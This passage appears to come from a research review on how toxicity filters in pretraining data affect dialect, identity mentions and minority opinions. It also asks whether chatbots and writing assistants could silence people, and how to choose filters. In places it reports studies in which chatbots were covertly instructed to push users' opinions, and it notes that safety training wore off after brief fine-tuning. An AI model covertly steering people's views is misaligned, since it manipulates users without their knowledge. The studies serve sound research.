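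A lack of text can't be the whole reason, because removing the least toxic 8% of the corpus improved recognition. The decline in general question answering, which reached 2.7% with the strictest filter, is harder to interpret because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the smaller amount of text may have caused it.

At the same threshold of 0.5, this filter removed 24% of the text, whereas only 0.6% of documents in the 2021 study scored that high. Much of the difference probably comes from the blocklist, which had already removed many high-scoring pages from the C4 used in 2021. Toxic documents also tend to be long, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. An auditor therefore can't use one corpus to predict how much a threshold will remove from another.

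The studies from 2021 and 2023 show that a filter's errors can carry over into a model trained on the filtered text, but their numbers don't describe current systems. The studies used small models, most developers now do extensive post-training before releasing a model, and Perspective is about to close.

### Some toxic text can make a model easier to control

In 2025, researchers began to question whether developers should remove toxic text at all. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each model twice. They then applied several methods of reducing toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores (from 0 to 100) on prompts that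 mostly concern minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before steering, but less toxic afterward. Steering finds the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then pushes the activity away from the toxic side. The benefit from steering was greatest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and declined above that.

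Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be trained on enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other ideas. A model has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a tiny artificial model, they found that the direction for a rare pattern overlapped less with its nearest neighbour as the pattern became more common. If toxicity overlaps with some harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity will suppress that concept too.

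If a filtered model represents toxicity and "gay" in nearly the same direction, steering it away from abuse would also steer it away from writing about gay people. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They measured toxicity with Perspective, which gives high scores to some harmless mentions of identity groups, so a model could also lower its toxicity score by not mentioning those groups. A follow-up should check whether the steered models can still write about the groups in the prompts.

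Adding 4chan also differs from switching off a filter. A typical filter removes harmless text too, and restoring that text might have a different effect.

### Knowledge and manners respond differently to filtering

Other recent experiments filter out specific knowledge instead of toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats, which left models without that knowledge and made it hard to add through later training. Filters for toxic or generally harmful text haven't had effects that last as well. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers, even after safety training.

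In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) suggest that a model trained on toxicity-filtered text struggles to tell abusive from harmless uses of the same words because it has seen too few abusive ones. They contrast it with a model that has never read about medicine, which can learn to refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words. The words in an insult are familiar to the filtered model because they also appear in harmless text.

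Their own experiment removed medical knowledge while trying to keep related knowledge, such as biology. Most filters delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead trained a classifier to judge each token in its context, and tried two ways of filtering the medical ones:

- **Loss masking** leaves the medical tokens in the text, so the model can read them as context, but it doesn't learn to predict them.
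- **Removal** replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. The effect also grew with model size. With token removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

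Token filtering could reduce some of the harm that blocklists do. If a page quotes a slur to condemn it, a developer could hide the slur and keep the argument. But if the classifier mistakes the argument for abuse, token filtering would remove the opinion, as deleting the page would. Nobody appears to have tested how token filtering for toxicity affects dialects, identity mentions or opinions.

Filtering also had more effect on larger models. If toxicity filters behave the same way, experiments from 2021 and 2023 would underestimate the filters' effect on today's models. The filtered models could still distinguish medical from non-medical text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model trained with little text on a dispute might similarly recognise the subject but confuse the positions within it, though this is only an analogy, since a medical specialty isn't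 an opinion.

### Training text can change a model's opinions

The experiments on filtering so far measure language, knowledge, stereotypes and toxicity. Evidence that training text affects a model's *opinions* comes from a study that added text instead of filtering it. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) trained two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They measured the models' responses to statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz. The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though not very far.

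The added text also affected which hate speech the models recognised after further training to detect it. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hate against minority groups, and the right-leaning versions at recognising hate against white people and men. A developer who builds a toxicity classifier on a politically skewed model could therefore pass the skew on to the next training corpus.

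Feng and colleagues' experiment is evidence of cause and effect, because they changed the text and the models' answers changed. It doesn't show what a toxicity filter does, because they trained each model on a large amount of one-sided text after its original training, whereas a filter removes scattered documents from both sides throughout training. The timing may matter as well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety-related data entered training, and found that models behaved more safely in ordinary use when it entered at the start or after the first fifth of training. Text added only at the end might have a different effect from the same text spread throughout.

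A second approach compares models with people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models' answers to about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The gap between the models' answers and the public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change. All the models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people.

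A poor match between a model's answers and a group's opinions doesn't show that a toxicity filter removed those opinions, since they may have been scarce before any filtering. Santurkar and colleagues also couldn't inspect the training data of the commercial models they tested.

Experiments therefore support the claim that filtering makes models worse at predicting dialect and identity text, with the reservations about tweets and text volume. The claim that filtering also makes models lose opinions is an inference. Filters probably remove some opinions more than others, and training text can shift a model's opinions, but researchers have shown these two things separately, and a typical filter may remove too little text to matter.

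### Check whether post-training is responsible

Post-training is the main alternative to filtering as an explanation for why an assistant doesn't express a view. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, base models (those without post-training) gave answers closest to those of moderate and lower-income Americans. Models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal and well-educated people. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave the most common view almost every time. It expressed approval of Joe Biden with a probability above 99%, although no large group of Americans was that close to unanimous.

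Such a model can suppress a minority view that it knows perfectly well. Suppose a base model expresses the view in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 0.25, and post-training makes it favour its likeliest answer so strongly that the odds are cubed. The view would then appear in only 1.5% of answers. If a filter had first reduced the view's share in the base model to 17.3%, it would appear in 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how to lay out a comparison:

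| | Unfiltered corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 17.3% |
| Assistant | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Comparing the two base models isolates the effect of the filter, and comparing a base model with its assistant isolates the effect of post-training. In this example, post-training reduces the minority view's share far more than the filter does. It also magnifies the effect of the filter, which reduces the view's share by about a seventh in the base model but by two-fifths in the assistant.

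Outsiders can rarely fill in the whole table, because developers seldom train a model on the unfiltered corpus, and many don't release their base models. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering the pretraining data, then training a separate safety model from the same base model and using it as one of two teachers for the final assistant. If Beam avoids an opinion, outsiders can't tell from its answers alone whether the filter, the safety teacher or the other teacher is the cause.

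Models with public intermediate versions are more useful. Ceron and colleagues could compare stages of post-training only for Olmo 3, because the other models in their study lacked suitable versions or data. They conclude that political positions matching the training data are already present in most base models and persist through post-training. This agrees with Lerner and Yvon's finding that post-training barely changed which parties' texts models predicted well. Post-training therefore doesn't always replace what a model learned earlier, although it made a large difference in the models Santurkar and colleagues tested.

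A base model continues text and may not answer a question at all, so a difference between its answers and the assistant's could come from the format. To compare the two fairly, researchers can give both the same unfinished passage, such as the opening of a letter to a newspaper, and count how often each position appears in the continuations. They should also ask the assistant directly for the best case for the view. If it makes a good case only when asked, it has still learned the view.

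When an assistant refuses to argue for a minority view, a little further training may help show whether it never learned the view or learned it and now suppresses it. Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical text and measured how much of it each needed to match an unfiltered model. A model that had learned medicine and then gone through a procedure to suppress it needed about a thirteenth as much text as one whose medical tokens had been removed before pretraining. An auditor could train the assistant on a few hundred essays for the minority view and test it on other essays after each round. Fast improvement would suggest that the view had been suppressed. Opinions may not behave like medical facts, so the auditor should first try the method on a view known to have been in the corpus.

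### Run the missing experiment on opinions

The experiment that would settle the question is now practical. Li and colleagues trained each of their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens in less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs. At that rate, training three models on each of three versions of a corpus would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. The models of Trhlik and colleagues take only about 30 hours each to train and would suit a first trial, but they are too limited to write an argument.

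C4 is the obvious corpus because the versions with and without the filter are both public. The researchers should choose a dispute that appears often enough for a small model to learn both sides. A sample of 20 billion tokens contains about 40 million C4 documents, so a view found in one document per million would appear in only about 40, and a small model probably wouldn't learn it with or without the filter. Same-sex marriage or the legal status of sex work would be better choices, because people on both sides write about them and the blocklist probably removes many of the pages.

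Each model would then be tested on predicting harmless essays from both sides, continuing neutral openings, and writing the best case for each position after a few examples. People who don't know which model wrote which text would label the positions in the continuations. If the view appears in 5% of continuations from the model trained on randomly reduced text and 2.5% of those from the model trained on filtered text, about 900 continuations from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The repeated runs matter here too, because a gap in only one pair of models could be an accident of training.

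The researchers should also count the texts supporting each side in all three versions of the corpus. If the filter halves a view's share of the corpus and the model expresses the view half as often, the link is clear. If the model hardly changes, the remaining texts were enough to teach it the view. The view might also disappear from the model's output after only a small loss from the corpus, in which case counting deleted texts would underestimate the harm.

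## Check whether models make people more silent

If a filter removes half the texts supporting a view, that loss happens once and needn't grow. It would become a spiral only if the model's answers led people who hold the view to write less of the text that trains the next model. They would have to take the answers as a sign of what others think and conclude that few people agree with them. The next crawl would then contain less of the view, and so would the next model's answers. Researchers have studied parts of this process, but no published study appears to have examined all of it.

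### How a loss could become a spiral

In this example with invented numbers, 30 of every 100 people hold a view. Each of them speaks with probability 0.2 + 1.6*e*, where *e* is the share of people they think agree with them. The other 70 always speak.

At first the holders judge their numbers correctly, so *e* is 0.30 and they speak with probability 0.68. The view then has 20.4 of the 90.4 voices, or 22.6%. If people take this as the true share, *e* falls to 0.226, fewer holders speak, and the view's share of the voices drops to 19.4%. The share keeps falling by smaller and smaller steps until it settles at 16.7%, where the share people perceive equals the share they produce.

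Now suppose people learn what others think only from models, and a filter keeps texts expressing the view at a selection ratio of 0.7, close to the ratio for African American English (AAE) under C4's blocklist. Each round, the filter multiplies the view's odds by 0.7 before anyone sees how common the view is.

| How people learn what others think | Share the holders perceive | Share of what people write |
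|---|---|---|
| From everything people write | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Only from models, every round | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| One-fifth from models, the rest directly | 15.0% | 15.9% |

If the filter acted once on the settled 16.7% and nobody reacted, the view would make up 12.3% of the filtered text. The return path lowers this to 9.6%. The filter therefore directly causes most of the fall from 16.7%, even though the example assumes that people have no other source.

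The result depends heavily on how strongly people react. In the example, people who hold the view always speak if they think half the population agrees with them, but speak 36% of the time if they think a tenth agrees. That 64-point gap is far larger than the 10 points or so implied by the studies pooled by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski. With a 10-point gap and the same starting point (a probability of 0.605 + 0.25*e*), the view would settle at 22.1% without a filter. With the filter, it would settle at 16.2% of what people perceive, compared with 16.5% if the filter acted only once, so the spiral would add almost nothing to the loss.

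The 0.2 in the formula represents the hard core, who speak regardless of what others think. Without it, the view would shrink towards zero. Committed speakers also matter in a simulation in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (Krishna, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), where placing people less prone to self-censorship in a network early on limited the spread of manipulative claims.

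The example also assumes that a view appears in model output in proportion to its share of the corpus, and that each crawl replaces the last. Developers often combine old crawls with new ones, which would slow a spiral.

Switching off the filter in this example would eventually bring the view back to 16.7%. In Castillo and Cozzo's model, however, a group that has fallen silent may stay silent if past reactions affect its members' decisions to speak strongly enough. Speaking and silence can both be stable for a group only if *βT* is at least 4, where *β* measures the strength of that effect and *T* is the share of members' contacts who agree with them. If half of their contacts agree, *β* must be at least 8. Nobody appears to have estimated *β* for people who use chatbots.

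### Do people treat chatbots as a guide to public opinion?

There is little direct evidence on whether language models make people more silent. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked people how much they trusted chatbots, experts, friends and family, search engines, the news media and social media on six subjects, including elections. But trust in chatbots doesn't show whether people use them to judge public opinion, since someone can trust a chatbot to explain how to register to vote without taking its answers as a sign of how their neighbours will vote.

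A chatbot might influence what people think the public believes without mentioning public opinion. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* reports that reading a false claim made people more likely to think that others believed it, and that this effect was as large as the effect on their own belief. The research didn't involve chatbots, but an argument that a chatbot repeats to millions of users might seem popular in the same way.

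AI summaries of customer reviews on shopping sites are probably the closest everyday case of AI reporting what others think. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested Amazon's summaries on 278 people and found that the summaries influenced opinions of the products, negative ones more than positive ones. Participants said they preferred customers' own reviews, and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. The experiment concerned what people thought of a product, not whether they would dare to disagree with other buyers in public.

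People sometimes defer to a machine's judgement. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in 32.7% of the trials where the system gave a different answer and 0.3% of those where it gave the same one. So they kept their answer in about two-thirds of the trials where the system's answer differed, even though they had no strong convictions about the question.

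Chatbots could also pass on people's mistaken beliefs about what others think. People tend to underestimate how many others support action on climate change, and *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models can predict those perceptions. A model that presented perceived support as actual support would understate how many people agree with supporters. An auditor can easily check for this by asking a model what share of the public holds a view and comparing its answers with a good survey.

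### Writing assistants can change a post without silencing anyone

A model can also affect the next crawl by changing what people write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans replied to a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

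People who wrote unaided argued in 28% of their sentences that social media is good. Those whose assistant favoured social media were "2.04 times more likely" to do so. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would mean a rise from 28% to about 44%. The assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains some of the influence, but the assistant also swayed people who spent four to six minutes on their posts.

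In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without one. The critical assistant also shifted opinions, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

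Everyone in this experiment had to write a post, so nobody fell silent. The assistant's effect is closer to preference falsification, since some people who would have argued one side ended up arguing the other. People can switch sides like this without fearing isolation.

The slant was also much stronger than a filter is likely to produce. Judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the assigned side. At first, when a participant argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3's suggestions took that side too, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary assistant without such instructions might therefore help people put unpopular views into words.

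*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments on more divisive subjects, with 2,582 people in total. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and participants' opinions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. The same arguments had less effect when presented as plain text, so part of the influence seems to come from writing with the assistant.

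*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. People often judged the assistant's suggestions before working out their own ideas, then developed the suggested ones. They felt in control throughout because they could always edit the text.

Assistants can also change how an opinion comes across even when nobody tells them to take a side. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,501 British adults wrote about political proposals, then received a paragraph that Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT had written from their rating, notes or text. The writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which.

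Readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. They also saw less anger and disgust in the text. On 22 of 29 measures, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike than the unaided ones. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

These changes could affect a minority view in opposite ways. A toxicity filter might keep more of the texts supporting it, because they sound less angry. But if everyone's opinions sound more extreme and more confident, someone unsure whether to disagree may find the discussion more intimidating. Röttger and colleagues did not test either possibility.

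### Ordinary use of a chatbot seems to persuade people very little

The experiments with writing assistants required people to think about a political subject, but in daily life people mostly ask chatbots about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more realistic conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

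Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Chatbots can evidently persuade people who choose to argue with them, but most users won't have such an argument unless they intend to.

This is the best reason to doubt that a filter could start a strong spiral through chatbots. A filtered model isn't instructed to argue against the missing view, so it should influence people less than a chatbot that is. However, the experiment measured what people believed, while the spiral of silence depends on what they think others believe. If the two change together, as in the research on false claims, the effect on what people think others believe would also be small, but nobody has checked this for chatbots. Eight weeks is also short compared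 with the years over which people may use these systems.

Other studies disagree about whether a model's unintended slant changes people's opinions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side changed people's positions, but models without that instruction had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. By contrast, the AlphaGalileo press release *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment with 1,912 participants in which those who read GPT-4o's default summaries of two historical events expressed more liberal opinions than those who read the Wikipedia entries.

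The two results may be compatible. People who chat with a model can steer the conversation towards what they already think, whereas a summary gives everyone the same text, possibly on a subject they know little about. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that, on four publicly debated topics, people who saw a slanted summary ended up closer to its position than people who saw none. An auditor worried about a return path should therefore examine search summaries as well as chatbots.

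Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may also make people with unpopular opinions feel less alone. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants thought the gap between their own opinion and the chatbot's had narrowed slightly during the conversation. There is weaker evidence that they found the chatbot too agreeable. At least half rated it 5 or more out of 9 for excessive agreement, but 5 meant neutral and the average ratings were below 5.

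A separate question is whether an agreeable chatbot makes people bolder. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or gave both sides. People who used the supportive chatbot spoke more agreeably when they later talked to another person, and people who used the opposing one were more likely to change their minds. Everyone had to take part in the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether any of the chatbots would have kept people out of it.

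### When models train on text that models wrote

Text written by models can enter the next training corpus directly. Nobody knows exactly how much of the web it makes up, partly because so much text is part human and part machine. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences alone, accepted 11.5% entirely from the model, and wrote about 25% jointly. The machine-written share of those posts is 11.5% or about 37%, depending on whether the joint sentences count. Estimates for the whole web have the same problem, and also depend on software that can mistake human writing for a machine's.

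The share of new text written by models matters because models tend to favour common answers over rare ones. Suppose 5% of the texts people write on a subject support a certain view, and a model writes such texts half as often as they appear in its training data. If models write half of every new corpus, the view's share falls to 3.75% in the first round and settles at 3.3%. If they write 90%, it settles at 0.9%. If they write everything, the view's share halves every round until the view disappears. New human writing prevents this, provided the people who hold the view keep writing.

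Chance can also eliminate a very rare view. Suppose a model reproduces the balance of opinion perfectly and one text in 1,000 supports the view. If the next corpus contains 1,000 machine-written texts on the subject and no human ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them supports it, and a model trained only on that corpus would see no examples of the view. With 100,000 texts the risk would be negligible. Researchers call the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on model output "model collapse", and the loss of rare content is an early sign of it.

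A toxicity filter could speed up the loss by removing some of the human texts that keep a view in circulation. To check for this, an auditor can calculate the filter's selection ratio separately for pages published before and after chatbots became popular. If the view's share falls over time even before filtering, the cause of that fall must be what people and models write or what the crawler collects.

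### People may change their dialect to be understood

Speakers of AAE have a practical reason to avoid it with a model that handles it badly. The detoxified models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2021 were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in AAE. Someone who gets an irrelevant answer may ask again in standard English, and after enough failures may start with standard English. Developers who train on users' conversations would then see less AAE and have less reason to improve how their models handle it.

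This argument is plausible, but it concerns the loss of a dialect. The person still asks the same question and may hold the same opinion. An opinion written in standard English instead of AAE could even be more likely to pass a blocklist. Most chatbot conversations also stay off the public web, so the change would reach a crawled corpus only if people also dropped the dialect in their posts or published what the assistant wrote.

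The second of these could have a large effect. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high for AI-assisted paragraphs, while the odds that they took the writer to be white were only slightly higher. The study didn't measure dialect. To test that directly, researchers could have AAE speakers write with and without an assistant, then ask other AAE speakers to identify the dialect features that remained.

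### Groups of AI agents are a poor guide to people

In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, 100 agents (copies of a language model) rated the same film in turn on a scale from 1 to 10. The agents were given a description of the film and, in some versions, the average of the earlier ratings, a persona, or both. When agents had both the average and a persona, a small early lead for favourable or unfavourable ratings tended to grow until one side dominated. When they had only the average, ratings stayed close to where they started. When they had neither, ratings were almost uniform, and all favourable for the example film.

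The study measured trends partly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the majority's share rises steadily. The correlation was close to 1 for the agents that saw both the average and a persona, but it was also close to 1 when the ratings barely changed, probably because of how the calculation treated ties. A second trend measure did distinguish these cases, so the finding doesn't depend on the correlation alone.

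Even so, the agents couldn't fall silent, because the instructions required each one to give a whole number and nothing else. They could only agree or disagree with the earlier ratings. They also had no friends to lose and no fear of isolation. The earlier ratings were shown to them as the "Movie average rating", so an agent that moves towards this number may be treating it as evidence of the film's quality.

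Zhong and colleagues conclude that a spiral of silence can emerge without emotion. A safer conclusion is that one side can come to dominate without anyone being afraid, as it might among people who trust one another's ratings. The experiment therefore neither supports nor contradicts Noelle-Neumann's explanation of why people keep quiet. It is more relevant to what agents publish. If many agents read and answer one another on public sites, a crawler will collect their posts, and an early majority among them could look like a consensus among people.

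### Test the return path on people

A direct experiment would change only what people think others believe:

1. Find people who hold a minority view, and record how common they think it is.
2. Randomly give them one of two chatbots for several weeks. When the subject comes up, one describes the view's support accurately and the other understates it. Neither argues for or against the view.
3. Ask again how common the view is, and whether they still hold it.
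4. Invite everyone to a real discussion of the subject among strangers, and count who posts the view.

If people in the second group think the view is rarer and still hold it but post it less, the chatbot has made them more silent. If they have changed their minds, it has persuaded them. If their estimates of how common the view is haven't changed, the return path fails at its first step. The researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in posting from 30% to 25%. They should tell participants the true figures afterwards.

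The understatement should be no larger than a filter could plausibly cause. With a selection ratio of 0.7, a view with 30% support would appear to have 23%. Testing a chatbot that put the view's support at 2% would show what a propagandist could do, but little about the effect of filtering.

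## Choose and adjust a filter

Developers have to decide what to remove from a corpus before anyone has tested how filtering affects minority views. They can still choose a filter that catches most abuse and removes little harmless text, and they can correct some of its mistakes. The evidence for these options mostly concerns safety, dialect and identity mentions, so their effects on minority views usually have to be inferred.

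### Decide whether to filter before pretraining

Developers can instead leave toxic text in the corpus and rely on post-training to stop the model from repeating it. According to *Dolma*, Meta appears to have done this with Llama 2. OpenAI removed erotic content and other documents that broke its usage policies before training GPT-4, although Stranisci and Hardmeier found no stated strategy for that model.

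The main argument for acting early is that the effects of post-training can wear off. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a corpus, then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests. At first, all the models refused nearly all such requests. After a little further training on school mathematics problems, the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of them, almost four times as many as before. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Arnett and colleagues add that its developer can't put a guardrail between the model and its users, so they argue that safety has to start with the data.

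Filtering can also benefit the groups whose text it removes too often, because much abuse targets them. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing toxic sentences made their small models less likely to prefer stereotypes. Unfiltered dialect text is also not a fair sample of how people write, because it includes caricature. Deas and colleagues found imitations of African American English (AAE) in C4, and switching off a filter brings back more such imitations along with genuine AAE.

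But very strict filtering can make a model less safe. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text with the safest of six grades, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, five percentage points more than without filtering. They suggest that the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. Longpre and colleagues (2023) and Li and colleagues (2025) also found disadvantages to removing toxic text. None of this is a reason to keep the worst abuse, since these experiments either removed far more than that or added text from a forum known for abuse. A light filter followed by post-training therefore seems the best default.

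### Choose between a word list and a classifier

A word list takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see which word caused a deletion. But it removes sex education and first-hand accounts of racism along with abuse. If a developer only has the resources for a word list, the list should leave out words that appear mostly in harmless text.

A classifier can make distinctions that a word list can't, if its training examples reflect them. One of the two classifiers in *Dolma* learned from obscene comments, with all other comments as counterexamples. Its developers wanted it to remove toxic text about sex and keep other text about sex.

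Language models usually judge context better than small classifiers, but they take much more computing time. Arnett and colleagues needed 205 minutes on one GPU to grade 100,000 texts with Llama 3.1, and five minutes with Celadon, their small classifier. At those speeds, a billion documents would take about 34,000 GPU-hours with Llama and 830 with Celadon. If Celadon flagged 5% of the documents and Llama checked only those, the total would be about 2,500 GPU-hours. The second check can restore harmless text that Celadon flagged, but it can't find abuse that Celadon missed.

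The rule for combining two classifiers also affects how much harmless text is lost. Maini and colleagues used the higher of two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Suppose each classifier wrongly flags 5% of a group's harmless texts, and their mistakes are independent. Deleting a text when either classifier flags it would lose 9.75% of those harmless texts, while deleting it only when both do would lose 0.25%. The gap would be smaller in practice because real classifiers share many mistakes. Requiring both to agree also lets more abuse through.

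### Choose how much to delete at a time

A filter can delete a whole site, a document, a sentence or a single token. Deleting sites works well for pornography and spam, where almost every page is unwanted. Deleting a large forum would also remove every harmless post on it.

Filters that delete whole documents are more likely to remove long essays by mistake than short ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and the developer deletes any document that contains a flagged sentence. A harmless essay of 40 sentences would have a 33% chance of deletion (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the developer deleted only the flagged sentences, the essay would lose 1% of its text on average.

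*Dolma* used sentence deletion for its web pages. Deleting sentences can make the remaining text misleading. If an essay quotes a racist claim and then says "This is false", readers of the shortened version can't tell what the author was denying. An auditor should read some of the shortened documents to check that they still express their authors' positions.

Deleting tokens is the most precise option, and it worked well when Rathi and Radford removed medical text. For toxicity, a developer would need a classifier that can judge each word of an insult in context. Until someone tests this, sentences are probably the best unit to filter in web pages.

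### Set the threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless text. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a corpus of 1 million documents, of which 20,000 are toxic, 10,000 are harmless and mention gay people, and 970,000 are other harmless documents. The selection ratio compares the two harmless groups. The last column shows how many more toxic documents each step catches for each additional harmless document mentioning gay people that it removes.

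| Threshold | Toxic caught | Harmless mentions lost | Other harmless lost | Selection ratio | Toxic caught per mention lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,000 (40%) | 200 (2%) | 0.2% | 0.98 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 12,000 (60%) | 600 (6%) | 0.5% | 0.94 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15,000 (75%) | 1,500 (15%) | 1.5% | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 17,000 (85%) | 3,000 (30%) | 5% | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 (95%) | 6,000 (60%) | 20% | 0.50 | 0.7 |

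A developer who considers losing one harmless mention as bad as keeping three toxic documents would stop at 0.5, because the next step removes only 1.3 more toxic documents for each harmless mention lost.

This rule disadvantages small groups. If the corpus had only 1,000 harmless mentions of the group and the percentages stayed the same, every figure in the last column would be ten times higher. Even the threshold of 0.1 would look worthwhile, although it deletes 60% of those mentions. Developers should therefore also set a minimum selection ratio. A minimum of 0.9 would rule out every threshold under 0.7 in the table.

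To fill in such a table for a real corpus, developers can group the documents by kind of text and range of scores, then have people judge which documents in a random sample from each group are toxic. They can estimate the totals by multiplying the share judged toxic in each sample by the size of its group and adding the results.

Sometimes moving the threshold has little effect. When Dolma's developers scored Reddit comments, most scores were close to 0 or 1, so they expected any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 to give similar results. If such a classifier wrongly scores harmless AAE text close to 1, raising the threshold won't help much, and the developer needs to correct the labels or change the classifier.

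Developers also disagree about what counts as toxic. *Apertus* treated a text as toxic if its total on the scales of Arnett and colleagues was above 0. Arnett and colleagues leave a text unchanged if its total is 3 or less, unless all three points come from one scale. They worried that removing too much would destroy the value of historical documents.

### Relabel the training data before trying to debias the classifier

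If raters mislabelled text in a dialect, the most direct fix is to relabel it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared relabelling with automated methods on 86,000 tweets from the Founta data. One automated method trains a simple second model on dialect alone, so that the main classifier learns to rely on other evidence. Another keeps only the third of the training examples that are hardest for a model to learn.

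They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in White-aligned English. They then changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that raters had labelled toxic.

The first column of results shows false alarms on AAE tweets. The next two show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had stated their race, whether or not the tweets were toxic. The last column shows the selection ratio calculated from those two figures.

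| Method | Harmless AAE flagged | White authors flagged | African American authors flagged | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 0.94 |
| Second model for dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 0.95 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 0.94 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 0.96 |

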